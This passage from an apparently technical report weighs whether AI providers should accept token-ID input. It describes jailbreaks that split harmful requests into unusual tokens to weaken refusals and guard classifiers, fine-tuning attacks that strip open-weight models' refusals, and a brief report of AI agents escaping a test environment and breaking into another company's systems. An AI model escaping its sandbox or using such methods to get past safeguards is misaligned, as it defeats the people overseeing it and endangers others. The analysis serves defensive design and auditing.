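A careful provider can decode token IDs and screen the text, so they would not hide harmful training examples. Control over the loss is a bigger problem, because a customer who sets the advantages can penalize any behaviour, including refusals, and a filter that reads only the text would miss the penalty. But customers can do this without token IDs, by using a grader that penalizes the same behaviour in text answers. A provider would learn more by checking the scoring rules and testing the finished model than by banning token IDs.

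The ban is more useful where customers generate answers with the model during training. According to Thinking Machines' *Parameters*, Tinker accepts token IDs both for training and for generating answers. If a closed model had the same interface, a customer could send it a harmful request in an unusual segmentation without submitting any training data for the provider to check. A server that kept the token record itself, as Miles does, would prevent this and still allow training on the exact tokens.

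## What embedding users, researchers and paying customers lose

Geh and colleagues expected people who compute embeddings, like those who fine-tune models, to need token-level access. An embedding service returns a vector, or list of numbers, for each passage of text. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers by default, according to OpenAI's guide *Vector embeddings*. A search program stores its documents' vectors, computes a vector for each query, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

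### Splitting long documents

OpenAI's embedding endpoint accepts strings or arrays of token IDs. It limits each input to 8,192 tokens and each request to 300,000, according to OpenAI's *Create embeddings* reference page. Most embedding models limit input length, so search software has to split long documents, as OpenSearch's *Text chunking* explains. Shorter passages also tend to give more focused vectors.

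Because the limits count tokens, the easiest method is to tokenize the document, cut the list of IDs and send the pieces as they are. An archived recipe, OpenAI's *Embedding texts that are longer than the model's maximum context length* (2023), does this with a text of 10,001 tokens:

1. Tokenize the text into 10,001 token IDs.
2. Cut after 8,191 tokens, which leaves a second piece of 1,810.
3. Send both arrays, and receive the vectors a and b.
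4. Keep both vectors, or combine them into (8,191a + 1,810b) / 10,001 and scale the result to length 1.

LangChain, a widely used library for building software on language models, follows the same method by default. However, OpenAI's reference page lists a limit of 2,048 items for any array. If OpenAI enforces that limit on token arrays, customers already have to send pieces of more than 2,048 tokens as text.

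A customer who can send only text must also decode each piece into a string before sending it. LangChain already has code for this, meant for servers that don't use OpenAI's tokenizer. The customer still needs a copy of the tokenizer to count tokens, but can get one even with a text-only interface if the provider publishes it.

The server then encodes each string again, which could change the token count but usually doesn't. A cut removes one pair of neighbouring tokens and creates no new pair, so by the pair rule of Vieira and colleagues, each piece normally encodes to the same tokens and gets the same vector.

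There are two exceptions. Tokens near the cut may change, because pre-tokenization depends on the surrounding text. A cut can also fall inside a character such as an emoji, which takes up at least three bytes that the tokenizer may spread over several tokens. Neither part is valid text on its own, so decoding replaces each with a placeholder symbol. The emoji is lost, and the placeholders may take a different number of tokens.

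Leaving a margin below the token limit solves the problem with the count. Cutting at 8,000 tokens instead of 8,191 gives pieces of 8,000 and 2,001, so the document still needs only two. Cutting at the end of a paragraph also avoids broken characters, and OpenAI's recipe suggests it for some texts because it helps preserve meaning.

Customers also need to count tokens to keep each request within the 300,000-token limit, which allows at most 36 pieces of 8,191 tokens. LangChain used to put up to 1,000 pieces in a request, and OpenAI rejected one that contained 673,477 tokens, according to LangChain's *fix(openai): Respect 300k token limit for embeddings API requests*. Customers can count the tokens equally well before sending text.

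Some embedding servers already accept only text. The manual page for one of them, OpenVINO's *OpenAI API embeddings endpoint*, lists only strings and lists of strings as input. In the LangChain bug report *Using AzureOpenAIEmbeddings throws input string is not valid*, a user of Microsoft's cloud service got the error "Input should be a valid string" when embedding two words. If a provider stopped accepting token arrays, existing programs would get similar errors until their owners changed a setting or updated the code. This would be a nuisance, but customers would lose almost nothing permanently.

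### What a ban would protect on an embedding endpoint

Unusual segmentations are dangerous because they weaken refusals, but an embedding endpoint returns a vector instead of an answer, so it has no refusals to weaken. A customer who sends [peng, uin] instead of [p, enguin] may get a slightly different vector, which affects only that customer's own search results. An outsider who plants a hostile document in someone else's search index doesn't choose its tokens, because the owner's software tokenizes the text.

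No published attack seems to depend on sending token arrays to an embedding endpoint. A token ID outside the vocabulary could crash a badly written server, but checking that every ID is in range can prevent this. The closest recorded case is OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3542* (2026), in which an invalid token ID crashed vLLM. The server had produced that ID itself while handling permitted requests, so a ban on token input would not have prevented the crash.

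A provider could therefore restrict its chat endpoint to text and leave its embedding endpoint alone.

### Sending vectors to a model that writes answers

Embeddings are a much greater risk when customers send them to a model that generates text. Such a model first replaces each token ID with a vector from a table. Some servers let customers skip this step and send the vectors themselves, called prompt embeddings.

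Sending embedding vectors gives customers more freedom than sending token IDs. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". A token ID selects one of these, but a customer who sends vectors can also choose (0.6, 0.3), which belongs to no token. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* confirms that a model can process vectors that aren't in its embedding table. Unlike a token ID, such a vector has no corresponding text for the provider to screen.

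Prompt embeddings have legitimate uses. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends them when another system, such as one that processes images, has already produced the vectors. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* also presents them as a way to keep sensitive text off the server. This gives little protection if the vectors come straight from the model's own embedding table, because whoever runs the server has the table and can match each vector to its token.

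In November 2025, prompt embeddings turned out to be a software risk as well. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM unpacked customers' vectors without checking them properly. One permitted format lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions, which the server expands into a full grid. A false position could make the server write outside the memory reserved for the grid, which could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. In its advisory, vLLM (2025) rated the flaw high in severity and warned that anyone with access to the API could exploit it.

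The first fix only turned prompt embeddings off by default. vLLM's *Missing validation of multimodal embeddings leading to DoS and potential RCE* (2026) called this "not sufficient", because servers with the feature turned back on were still exposed. OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) record two later flaws in the same feature.

| Disclosed | Flaw | Repaired in vLLM version |
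|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Unchecked positions | 0.11.1, by switching the feature off by default |
| January 2026 | Same flaw when the feature is on | 0.13.0 |
| July 2026 | Crash with certain models | 0.24.0 |
| August 2026 | Simultaneous requests could get past the new check | 0.26.0 |

vLLM's manual now tells operators to enable prompt embeddings only for users they trust. vLLM also limits how much memory the vectors may take up, since a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gigabytes.

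This is a good reason to refuse vectors from strangers, but it gives little reason to refuse token IDs. The original flaw came from unpacking a complicated data format, whereas token IDs are just a list of whole numbers. Text can also trigger such bugs, as in the vLLM crash described earlier, which users could cause just by spelling out image tokens.

### Better answers from unusual segmentations

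Some customers might want to choose how their prompts are split into tokens because the choice can improve the answer. Non-canonical splits lower performance on most tasks, but Zheng and colleagues found four tasks on which they improved Llama 3.1 8B's performance.

| Task | Canonical | Chosen segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Writing words whose initials form an acronym | 49.7 | 57.4 |
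| Choosing the right description of some code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |

*Scores out of 100.*

For the first three tasks, the researchers made every character its own token, which probably helps because the model receives each letter separately. For arithmetic, they grouped digits in threes from the right. Llama's tokenizer groups them from the left, so it splits 8492079913 into [849, 207, 991, 3]. Grouping from the right gives [8, 492, 079, 913], so matching tokens in the two numbers of a problem cover the same powers of ten.

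These gains need token input only when the text has to stay exactly the same, which arithmetic doesn't require. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested digit grouping on OpenAI's models through a text-only chat API by adding commas to the numbers. Accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4 (March 2023 versions).

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas, so the commas probably didn't help just because people often write numbers that way. Separators that kept the digits grouped from the left did not help. The models could also regroup the digits themselves when examples in the prompt showed them how. A customer can similarly put spaces between the letters of a word. These models are also old, and a current one can use a calculator for long sums.

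A sampling method that Jain and colleagues tested on OLMo 2 7B is harder to replace. Normally, a user who wants several attempts at a problem lets the model choose its words partly at random. Jain and colleagues instead gave the model the same problem split into tokens in several ways, and had it pick the most probable token at every step. This could hurt performance on easy problems, but it solved some programming tasks that ordinary sampling missed. The method changes the tokens without changing the wording, so it needs token input. A text-only customer could rephrase the problem instead.

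Changing the tokens without changing the wording is useful to researchers because any effect must then come from the tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi could compare languages this way because they used open-weight models. Nobody outside the company that runs a model can repeat such a study through a text-only interface.

### Checking a bill

Most providers charge by the token, so customers have a reason to care how a model split its answer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" as [Dam, ascus]. A dishonest provider could report [Da, ma, s, cus] and charge for four tokens instead of two, and the customer would see the same word.

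To check the billed token count, the customer needs to see the output as tokens, preferably with the probability of each one. Many providers use top-p sampling, in which the model chooses only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If a reported token falls outside that group, the model cannot have produced it, and the customer can dispute the bill.

This makes cheating harder but does not prevent it. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest segmentation that passes the test is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens, checks whether the result is still plausible, and reports the true tokens if it is not. With Llama 3.2 1B, it overcharged by up to 11.2% at p = 0.99, but only 1.8%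 at 0.95 and 0.28% at 0.90. The researchers had set the model to choose its words unusually freely, which makes odd segmentations easier to pass off as real.

One proposal is to charge by the character instead of by the token. If two segmentations of a word have different prices, a provider gains by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, a token must cost exactly as much as its characters would cost separately. At an average of four characters per token, $10 per million tokens is equivalent to $2.50 per million characters. "Damascus" would then cost the same however the model splits it. The provider's profit would vary, however, because text that breaks into many short tokens takes more computation per character.

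Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for this reasoning but usually show only a summary. In one API call reproduced in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), the customer received a 326-token answer and also paid for 2,624 reasoning tokens.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested three systems for auditing such bills and got past all of them. One system checks whether samples of the reasoning are relevant to the answer, so a provider can repeat real passages and charge for them again. This inflated the token count by 1,469% on average, which would turn a correct $100 bill into one of about $1,569. Another system failed to detect a provider reporting 50.85% too many tokens, even when the customer could read all the reasoning, because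 the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way.

Hoque and colleagues conclude that audits need evidence the provider does not control, such as a cryptographic proof of the computation or a second run by someone else. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a less demanding system that matches each charge to a signed receipt and adds 54 to 66 milliseconds to a request's processing time. The system rejected all 1,600 attacks in the test, but it guarantees only that charges match the evidence it receives, so it probably would not catch a provider that signs a false count.

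None of these checks requires the customer to send token IDs. With a published tokenizer, a customer can count the tokens in a text prompt, except those the chat template adds. A provider can therefore refuse token input and still let customers check the visible part of their bills, as long as it reports the output tokens.

### Outside audits

Auditors mostly want deeper access to models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries and read the answers will miss too much. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and works on any kind of model.

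*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a middle level, grey-box access, which can include log-probabilities, some internal activations and input embeddings. White-box access adds full activations and gradients. Log-probabilities help auditors measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities for that answer, the auditor can calculate its probability without having to sample it.

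More access helps with some audit questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as auditors and varied their access to the audited models. When the task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the hidden layer nearest the output helped most, and layers further from the output added little. More access sometimes didn't help with kinds of lie that were absent from the networks' training. Access to hidden layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answers for others, though that test used small classifiers. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups differently, extra queries and computing power mattered more.

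In all these cases, the auditor can send ordinary text but needs to see more of what the model does with it. An interface that returns only the answer would block most of this work, whether it accepts text or token IDs.

In practice, auditors face tighter limits than being restricted to text input. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box API access, at the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

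Only one audit requires token input. It tests whether a model still refuses a request when the same text is split into different tokens. The result matters even when customers can send only text, because someone could steal the model's weights or find an endpoint that accepts token IDs. A provider could give auditors token access for this test without offering it to other customers.

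## Checking or limiting token input instead of forbidding it

Supporters of token access say a provider can accept token IDs and still protect a model as well as a ban would. The most direct way is for the server to convert the customer's tokens to text and back to tokens before the model reads them.

### Two versions of the check

Suppose the small tokenizer from earlier numbers its tokens l = 1, o = 2, w = 3, e = 4, r = 5, lo = 6, low = 7 and er = 8. A customer sends 6, 3, 8, which is [lo, w, er].

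1. The server decodes the IDs and gets "lower".
2. It encodes "lower" and gets 7, 8, which is [low, er].
3. A server that retokenizes passes 7, 8 to the model. A server that only checks compares the two sequences, finds a difference and returns an error.

In the notation used earlier, the first server replaces every sequence v with τ(κ(v)), and the second accepts v only if τ(κ(v)) = v. In both cases the model receives only sequences that the tokenizer produces from text, so the proof for text-only interfaces also applies.

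Retokenization decodes a customer's tokens into text and tokenizes that text again, so the customer gets the same result as they would from a text-only interface. Old software that sends arrays of token IDs keeps working, but customers can't choose how the text is split into tokens.

The strict check takes little computation, because under byte-pair encoding the server only has to test neighbouring pairs. The server can also stop at the first failure, because once a sequence is non-canonical, no further tokens can make it canonical. In the example, [lo, w] fails whatever tokens follow. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) proves this for byte-pair encoding and two other common methods, Unigram and WordPiece.

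### Whether duplicate tokens leave a gap

Geh and colleagues say that retokenizing all inputs "completely solves the problem" if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that the conversion between text and tokens is one-to-one. They add that most tokenizers in use are not bijective. In Gemma 2, for example, the IDs 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". They count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

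Geh and colleagues probably mean the condition to require that no two token IDs stand for the same string, which is what their example and counts are about. Taken literally, it would require every token sequence to decode to a different string. The string "lower" would then have only one segmentation, and there would be no attack to stop.

Retokenization doesn't need this condition either. If "q" has two IDs and a customer sends the unusual one, the server decodes it to "q" and encodes that as the usual ID. This removes the customer's choice between the two IDs, which an attacker would want to keep. With duplicate IDs, retokenization therefore loses information but still blocks segmentation attacks.

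The counts also make the problem look larger than it is, because they count pairs of IDs. A group of k IDs that all decode to the same string contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so a single group of 788 IDs, about 0.6% of Llama 3's vocabulary, is enough to produce the model's total.

Such large groups most likely come from tokens that hold only part of a character, since decoding turns them all into the same placeholder symbol. This would explain Gemma 2's count exactly. Its vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, and 128 of those bytes never form a character alone. The tokens for those 128 bytes and the ordinary token for the placeholder symbol make 129 IDs, which form 129 × 128 / 2 = 8,256 pairs. The other 125 pairs would be cases like "q", which has one ID for the letter and another for its byte.

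If an honest customer's sequence ends in the middle of an emoji or other character, retokenization replaces the fragment with the placeholder, and the strict check rejects the sequence. The check has to compare token IDs rather than decoded text, because the decoded text can look the same before and after re-encoding. Dong and Qin found this in three model answers that had stopped inside a character.

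Control tokens leave a gap that is unrelated to bijectivity. In three of the answers Dong and Qin collected, a Llama model had spelled out a control token in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding turned the spelling into the real control token. An attacker could use a retokenizing server in the same way, by sending harmless ordinary tokens that the server converts into control tokens.

| What the customer sends | Server that retokenizes | Server that checks |
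|---|---|---|
| A second ID for the same letter | Replaces it with the usual ID | Rejects it |
| Part of a character | Replaces it with a placeholder | Rejects it |
| A control token's written form in ordinary tokens | Converts it into the control token | Rejects it |
| A control token's ID | Lets it through | Lets it through |

*Results with a tokenizer that converts control strings into control tokens and back.*

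The last row shows that neither server stops a customer from inserting control tokens directly. A control token's ID decodes to its written form, which encodes back to the same ID, so the sequence passes. A provider has to add a separate rule, such as accepting token IDs only for the content of each message, rejecting any reserved ID found there, and placing the template's control tokens itself. A server that retokenizes also has to encode message content separately, as Yang and colleagues propose for text. With these additions, both servers block what a text-only interface blocks.

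### How often honest customers would fail

As Microsoft's [H, AVING] example showed, the strict check can reject an accurate record of a model's answer, and retokenization brings back drift.

How often this happens depends on the language and the task. Chatzi and colleagues gave two open-weight models short texts from Wikipedia and asked them to translate the texts, correct their spelling or reword them.

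| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase in English | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Correct spelling in English | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Translate into German | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Translate into Swahili | 18.6% | 37.2% |
| Translate into Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |

*Share of answers that were not fully canonical, from Chatzi and colleagues.*

Dong and Qin found much lower rates on arithmetic and school mathematics in English. Apart from the smallest model on school problems, no model exceeded 0.39% in any setting. Part of the gap may be due to sampling settings, since Dong and Qin excluded the least likely tokens at each step, whereas Chatzi and colleagues let the models choose from the whole vocabulary.

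Commercial models also produce non-canonical tokenizations. Some of their APIs don't reveal output tokens, so Chatzi and colleagues looked for identical answers with different token counts. They found such pairs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. With GPT-5 mini, at least 7% of the prompts in Turkish and Swahili produced them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced no such pairs, but a few of its answers (under 1%) had token counts that differed from the canonical ones.

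Long conversations fail the check more often than single answers, because one odd token makes the whole sequence non-canonical. If each answer has a 0.39% chance of containing one, a conversation with ten answers has about a 4% chance of failing. At Qwen's 17.6% rate in German, the chance is 86%. These figures assume that the answers are independent, but in practice a model tends to repeat itself. When GPT-4o mini split a word unusually in a long German translation, it split every later occurrence the same way 88% of the time.

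A provider might allow a few odd tokens instead of none, since real answers contain so few. In Dong and Qin's audit, affected answers had an average of 2.6. But the type of difference doesn't help distinguish a model's error from an attack. In 201 of the 274 differences they found, the model had used more tokens than the tokenizer would have, which is the same pattern an attacker produces by breaking up words.

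A fixed limit per message would be safer than a percentage of the whole prompt, because an attacker could stay under a percentage by adding pages of ordinary text. Harmfulness tended to rise with distance from the canonical tokenization, so a low limit should remove much of the effect. However, Geh and colleagues did not test such a limit, and an attacker would search for the most effective segmentation within it.

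### Making the model write canonical tokens

Chatzi and colleagues propose a method, canonical generation, that would remove the conflict by stopping the model from choosing any token that would make its answer non-canonical. Their concern was price, since Qwen could write the same German sentence in 26 tokens or 28, and a customer would pay more for the 28-token version.

Suppose the model has written [lo] and gives "er" a probability of 0.6, "l" 0.3 and "w" 0.1. The pair [lo, w] is non-canonical, so the method sets the probability of "w" to zero. It then divides the other two probabilities by their total, 0.9, which gives 0.67 for "er" and 0.33 for "l".

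The program puts the tokens in a random order that favours the likely ones and takes the first that passes the check, because checking every token in the vocabulary at every step would be slow. If canonical tokens have 99% of the probability, it makes about one check per step.

The method can make answers worse. In the example, a model that has written [lo] can no longer write "low", because it would have had to choose the single token [low] earlier. Chatzi and colleagues measured the effect on the answers that the method changed. Qwen's score for translation into German fell from 0.73 to 0.71, and Llama's accuracy on German mathematics problems stayed at 0.37. Llama's score for Portuguese spelling correction fell the most, from 0.81 to 0.72. Most answers are already canonical and would not change.

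With this method, the strict check would accept the text of every answer the model wrote. The method would also remove the retokenization drift caused by segmentation, but not the drift caused by changes to the text. A training program would have to use the adjusted probabilities, because the server sampled from them. The provider would also have to apply the method to all output, including output for customers who never send tokens.

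### Exempting the server's own output

A less intrusive solution is to let the model write as it likes and exempt its recorded answers from the check. This could work in three steps:

1. The server stores the token IDs of each answer it generates, under the customer's account and the conversation.
2. When the customer continues the conversation, the server puts the stored IDs in the places where the model's answers belong.
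3. It checks or retokenizes everything else.

Microsoft's [H, AVING] would then pass as part of a recorded answer, while an attacker's [peng, uin] in a user message would not. Restricting where unusual segmentations are allowed matters because a customer could otherwise ask the model to repeat a harmful request many times, wait for an unusual segmentation, and send that back as a user message.

Training systems such as Miles already do the first two steps. According to *Miles v0.1*, a request without its session's key produces an error. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version for training a commercial coding agent. The agent sends ordinary messages. The server turns them into token IDs and generates the answer from exactly those IDs. It saves the IDs only after delivering the answer, so a broken connection can't leave a false record. If an older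 agent program doesn't state whether a request comes from the main agent or a helper, the server rejects the request instead of inferring the source. Training then uses only tokens that the server can show the model produced.

Both systems belong to organizations that train their own models and don't have to defend them against hostile customers. A public provider would also have to store conversations, which some customers do not want. It could avoid storing them by returning a cryptographic signature with each answer. The customer would keep the tokens and send them back with the signature, and the server would check that nobody had changed them.

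LMSYS describes another comparison, which Miles uses to find errors in its training records. Miles first checks that two versions of a conversation have the same control tokens in the same order. It then decodes the tokens between them and compares the text, because comparing token IDs would flag harmless differences in segmentation. A provider should not use this method to check customers' input, because segmentation attacks leave the text unchanged and would all pass the text comparison.

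The exemption doesn't help customers whose unusual tokens aren't recorded on the provider's server, such as those who want to train one model on another's output or test how a model reads [peng, uin].

### Guard classifiers that read the text

A provider could accept tokens as submitted and rely on a guard classifier to catch harmful requests. Geh and colleagues' results seem to count against this, since altered tokens raised Llama Guard's miss rate on AdvBench from 3.27% to 16.15%.

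However, the researchers gave the classifier the altered tokens. In deployment, the server can instead decode the customer's tokens and let the classifier's own tokenizer encode the text. The classifier then receives the same input as for an ordinary request, so its miss rate returns to 3.27% however the attacker segmented the text.

This repairs the classifier but not the model behind it, which still receives the altered tokens. Multiplying the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating by the classifier's miss rate gives a rough estimate of how often a harmful request would get such an answer.

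| Arrangement | Llama 3 with Llama Guard | Gemma 2 with ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tokens, no classifier | 23.65% | 6.14% |
| Altered tokens, classifier reads the same tokens | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Altered tokens, classifier reads the text | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Text-only interface with classifier | 0.03% | 0.3% |

*Estimated share of AdvBench attempts that get an answer with the worst rating, calculated from results by Geh and colleagues.*

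Checking the text with Llama Guard cuts the estimate by almost four fifths. ShieldGemma helps little because it misses more than half of these requests even in their normal form. A text-only interface with the same classifier does better by a factor of about 22 for Llama 3 and 11 for Gemma 2.

The estimates assume that the classifier's misses are independent of the model's refusals. That is probably too optimistic, because a request that seems harmless enough to pass the classifier may also get past the model. But a classifier is clearly no substitute for controlling the tokens, since a provider can use both.

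A classifier can also check the model's answers. This is a useful second layer, because changing how a prompt is split into tokens doesn't disguise a harmful answer. The same test didn't measure this second layer.

Training could make a classifier or a model less sensitive to segmentation. Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had learned only from canonically tokenized text, on letter puzzles with randomly split tokens. Its accuracy then stayed almost constant however finely they split the test questions, and it did no worse on normally tokenized ones. So at least for such puzzles, a model doesn't need new pretraining to become robust to segmentation.

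How well the training protected a model depended on which token splits it used. A common method of splitting tokens at random favours some segmentations and never produces others. Models trained with this method performed well on random splits but much worse on the most damaging splits the researchers could find. Training on evenly chosen splits gave better protection. Attackers also search for damaging splits, so a provider would have to test refusals against a similar search before relying on this training.

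### Limiting who can send tokens, and where

The remaining option is to allow unusual tokens, but only in certain places or for certain customers. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposes that developers keep AI systems on their own servers and let people use them remotely, instead of handing out copies, so that developers can prevent dangerous uses while leaving safe ones open. The paper is about access to whole systems, but the same reasoning applies to a single feature.

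Limits by endpoint are the easiest to justify. A provider can accept any token IDs for embeddings, where there are no refusals to weaken, and only text or canonical tokens for chat. Limits by purpose are harder to enforce, because a customer with access "for training" could use it to send harmful prompts. The design of the server that Li and colleagues built could partly solve this problem. The server gives each training task its own temporary key and a maximum number of turns, so it can tie every request to a task and refuse those beyond the limit. If the provider also approved the tasks in advance, an attacker would have few opportunities to misuse the access.

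Limiting token access by customer requires vetting. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its more advanced models through the API. One ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. A provider could require a similar check for token access, or ask for more information, such as a description of the project.

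The objection to vetting is that it favours large, established customers. A company with a legal department can fill in forms and wait for approval, but a student, a hobbyist or a researcher without an institution may lack suitable documents or live in a country whose documents the provider doesn't accept. Small users are also least able to afford to run a large model themselves.

This objection is strongest if customers need approval to send any tokens at all. A provider can avoid most of the harm by accepting canonical tokens from everyone, exempting recorded answers, and requiring approval only for other non-canonical sequences. The requirement would then affect only a small group, mostly people who study tokenization, train on another model's output or audit refusals. Anyone in this group who fails the vetting still can't send these sequences, but a provider could reduce this harm by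 accepting a reference from a university or an approved customer.

Vetting customers makes misuse traceable, but it does not block attacks as retokenization does. An approved customer may turn hostile, or a thief may steal the customer's key. Tracing misuse requires logs that contain token IDs as well as text. A program can then run the round-trip check on the logs and flag user messages with many non-canonical pairs for a person to review.

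## Why access rules do not protect open-weight models

Text-only input, retokenization and customer vetting all need a server that the provider controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without that server. The download normally includes a tokenizer, which a program on the user's machine uses to turn text into token IDs for the model. The user can skip the tokenizer and enter the IDs for [peng, uin] directly.

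The developer of an open-weight model can't stop users from giving it non-canonical input, meaning token sequences that its tokenizer would not produce from text. Releasing the model without a tokenizer would make it useless to everyone, and anyone can delete a check from software that runs on their own computer. A licence could forbid non-canonical input, but nobody would notice a breach on a private machine.

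Developers also can't fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A provider with an API can turn off token input on the day someone publishes an attack. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 were already public when Geh and colleagues published their attack, and the people who had downloaded them still have the vulnerable versions.

### How much token access adds to the risk

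A person who has the weights can also change them, for example by fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals survive such tampering by testing nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered its internal vectors while it ran.

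For each attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers. They excluded settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth of its original value, because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without that rule, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's score from 59% to 18%, and a model that badly damaged may comply with a harmful request without being much help.

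Every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 scale that Geh and colleagues used, under the attack that worked best against it. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. A smaller test of two larger models found that size gave no protection. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 after training on only 64 harmful examples.

Changing the segmentation achieves less than fine-tuning. In tests by Geh and colleagues, it raised Llama 3's average score to between .275 and .517, depending on the collection of requests. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests, and Hossain and colleagues reported the best of many attempts. Fine-tuning is also more practical for the attacker because it changes the model permanently, whereas the segmentation search must be repeated for each request.

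Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They also tested a published version of Llama 3 8B trained against simulated tampering. Its worst harmfulness score under attack was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but before any attack it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version.

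Some defences work against a weak attacker. Against an attack limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, one defence reduced Qwen3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the same attack at full strength, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on how these defences wear off as training continues, points out that the attacker alone decides how much training to do. A defence that lasts a few hundred steps therefore only delays someone who can run a few thousand.

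Token access adds little to the risk from most open models, because anyone who has it can also use a stronger method, such as fine-tuning. The most likely exception is a very large model. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, so some people could run Kimi K3 but not fine-tune it. They might find it useful to split text into tokens in an unusual way, at least until someone else fine-tuned the model and shared the result.

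Kimi K3 did not refuse some requests for help with hacking, so an attacker could make them in plain text. British and American government institutes tested the model's hacking abilities in July 2026, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting.

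### Companies that host open models

Few people have the hardware for the largest open models. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most users therefore rely on a company that hosts the model. If that company accepts only text, its customers can't choose how the text is split into tokens, for the same reasons as with a closed model.

If a company restricts its API to text, the rule applies only to that company's customers. An attacker can run an open-weight model on rented servers instead, or use a host that accepts token IDs, such as Tinker.

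A host that accepts only text is also easier to attack when its model is open, because the attacker can run a search such as GCG on a private copy and send the host any result that still works when written as text. The attack should work about as well on the host's model as on the copy, unless the host has modified the model, added instructions the attacker doesn't know, or put a guard classifier in front of it.

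The restriction is more useful when the attacker wants something only the host's system can provide. Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent on an open model and gives it access to account records. A downloaded copy has no access to those records, so the attacker has to go through the bank's server, where a text-only rule applies. The bank can also keep logs and block users, which it can't do for a private copy.

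### Whether attacks found on open models work on closed ones

A segmentation attack can't move from an open model to a closed one as text. If an attacker finds a segmentation that makes Llama 3 comply with a harmful request, decoding it just gives back the original request in ordinary words. The closed model's server encodes that text in the canonical way, and the model treats it like any other copy of the request.

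Even if a closed model's endpoint accepted token IDs, an attacker could not directly reuse the attack there. The closed model probably has a different vocabulary, in which the same IDs stand for other text and some of the pieces may not exist. The attacker could still apply the same idea by splitting the words with the new vocabulary, but the original segmentation was found by searching on another model.

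Token-level attacks transfer more easily between models with the same tokenizer. The segmentations that Geh and colleagues found on Llama 3 also made Llama Guard miss more harmful requests, although nobody had tuned them to do so. A company that builds a private model on an open one and keeps its tokenizer should therefore expect attackers to develop attacks on the public version. It has a stronger reason to refuse token IDs than a company that uses its own model and tokenizer.

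Attacks that change the wording can be sent as text, and open models help attackers find them. The *SALSA* tests described earlier showed this with GPT-4o, but that model dates from 2024, so the tests are weak evidence about the closed models of late 2026. Attackers don't always need open models, since the more recent attack by Davies and colleagues worked with only an ordinary customer's access.

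### Training a model on varied tokenizations

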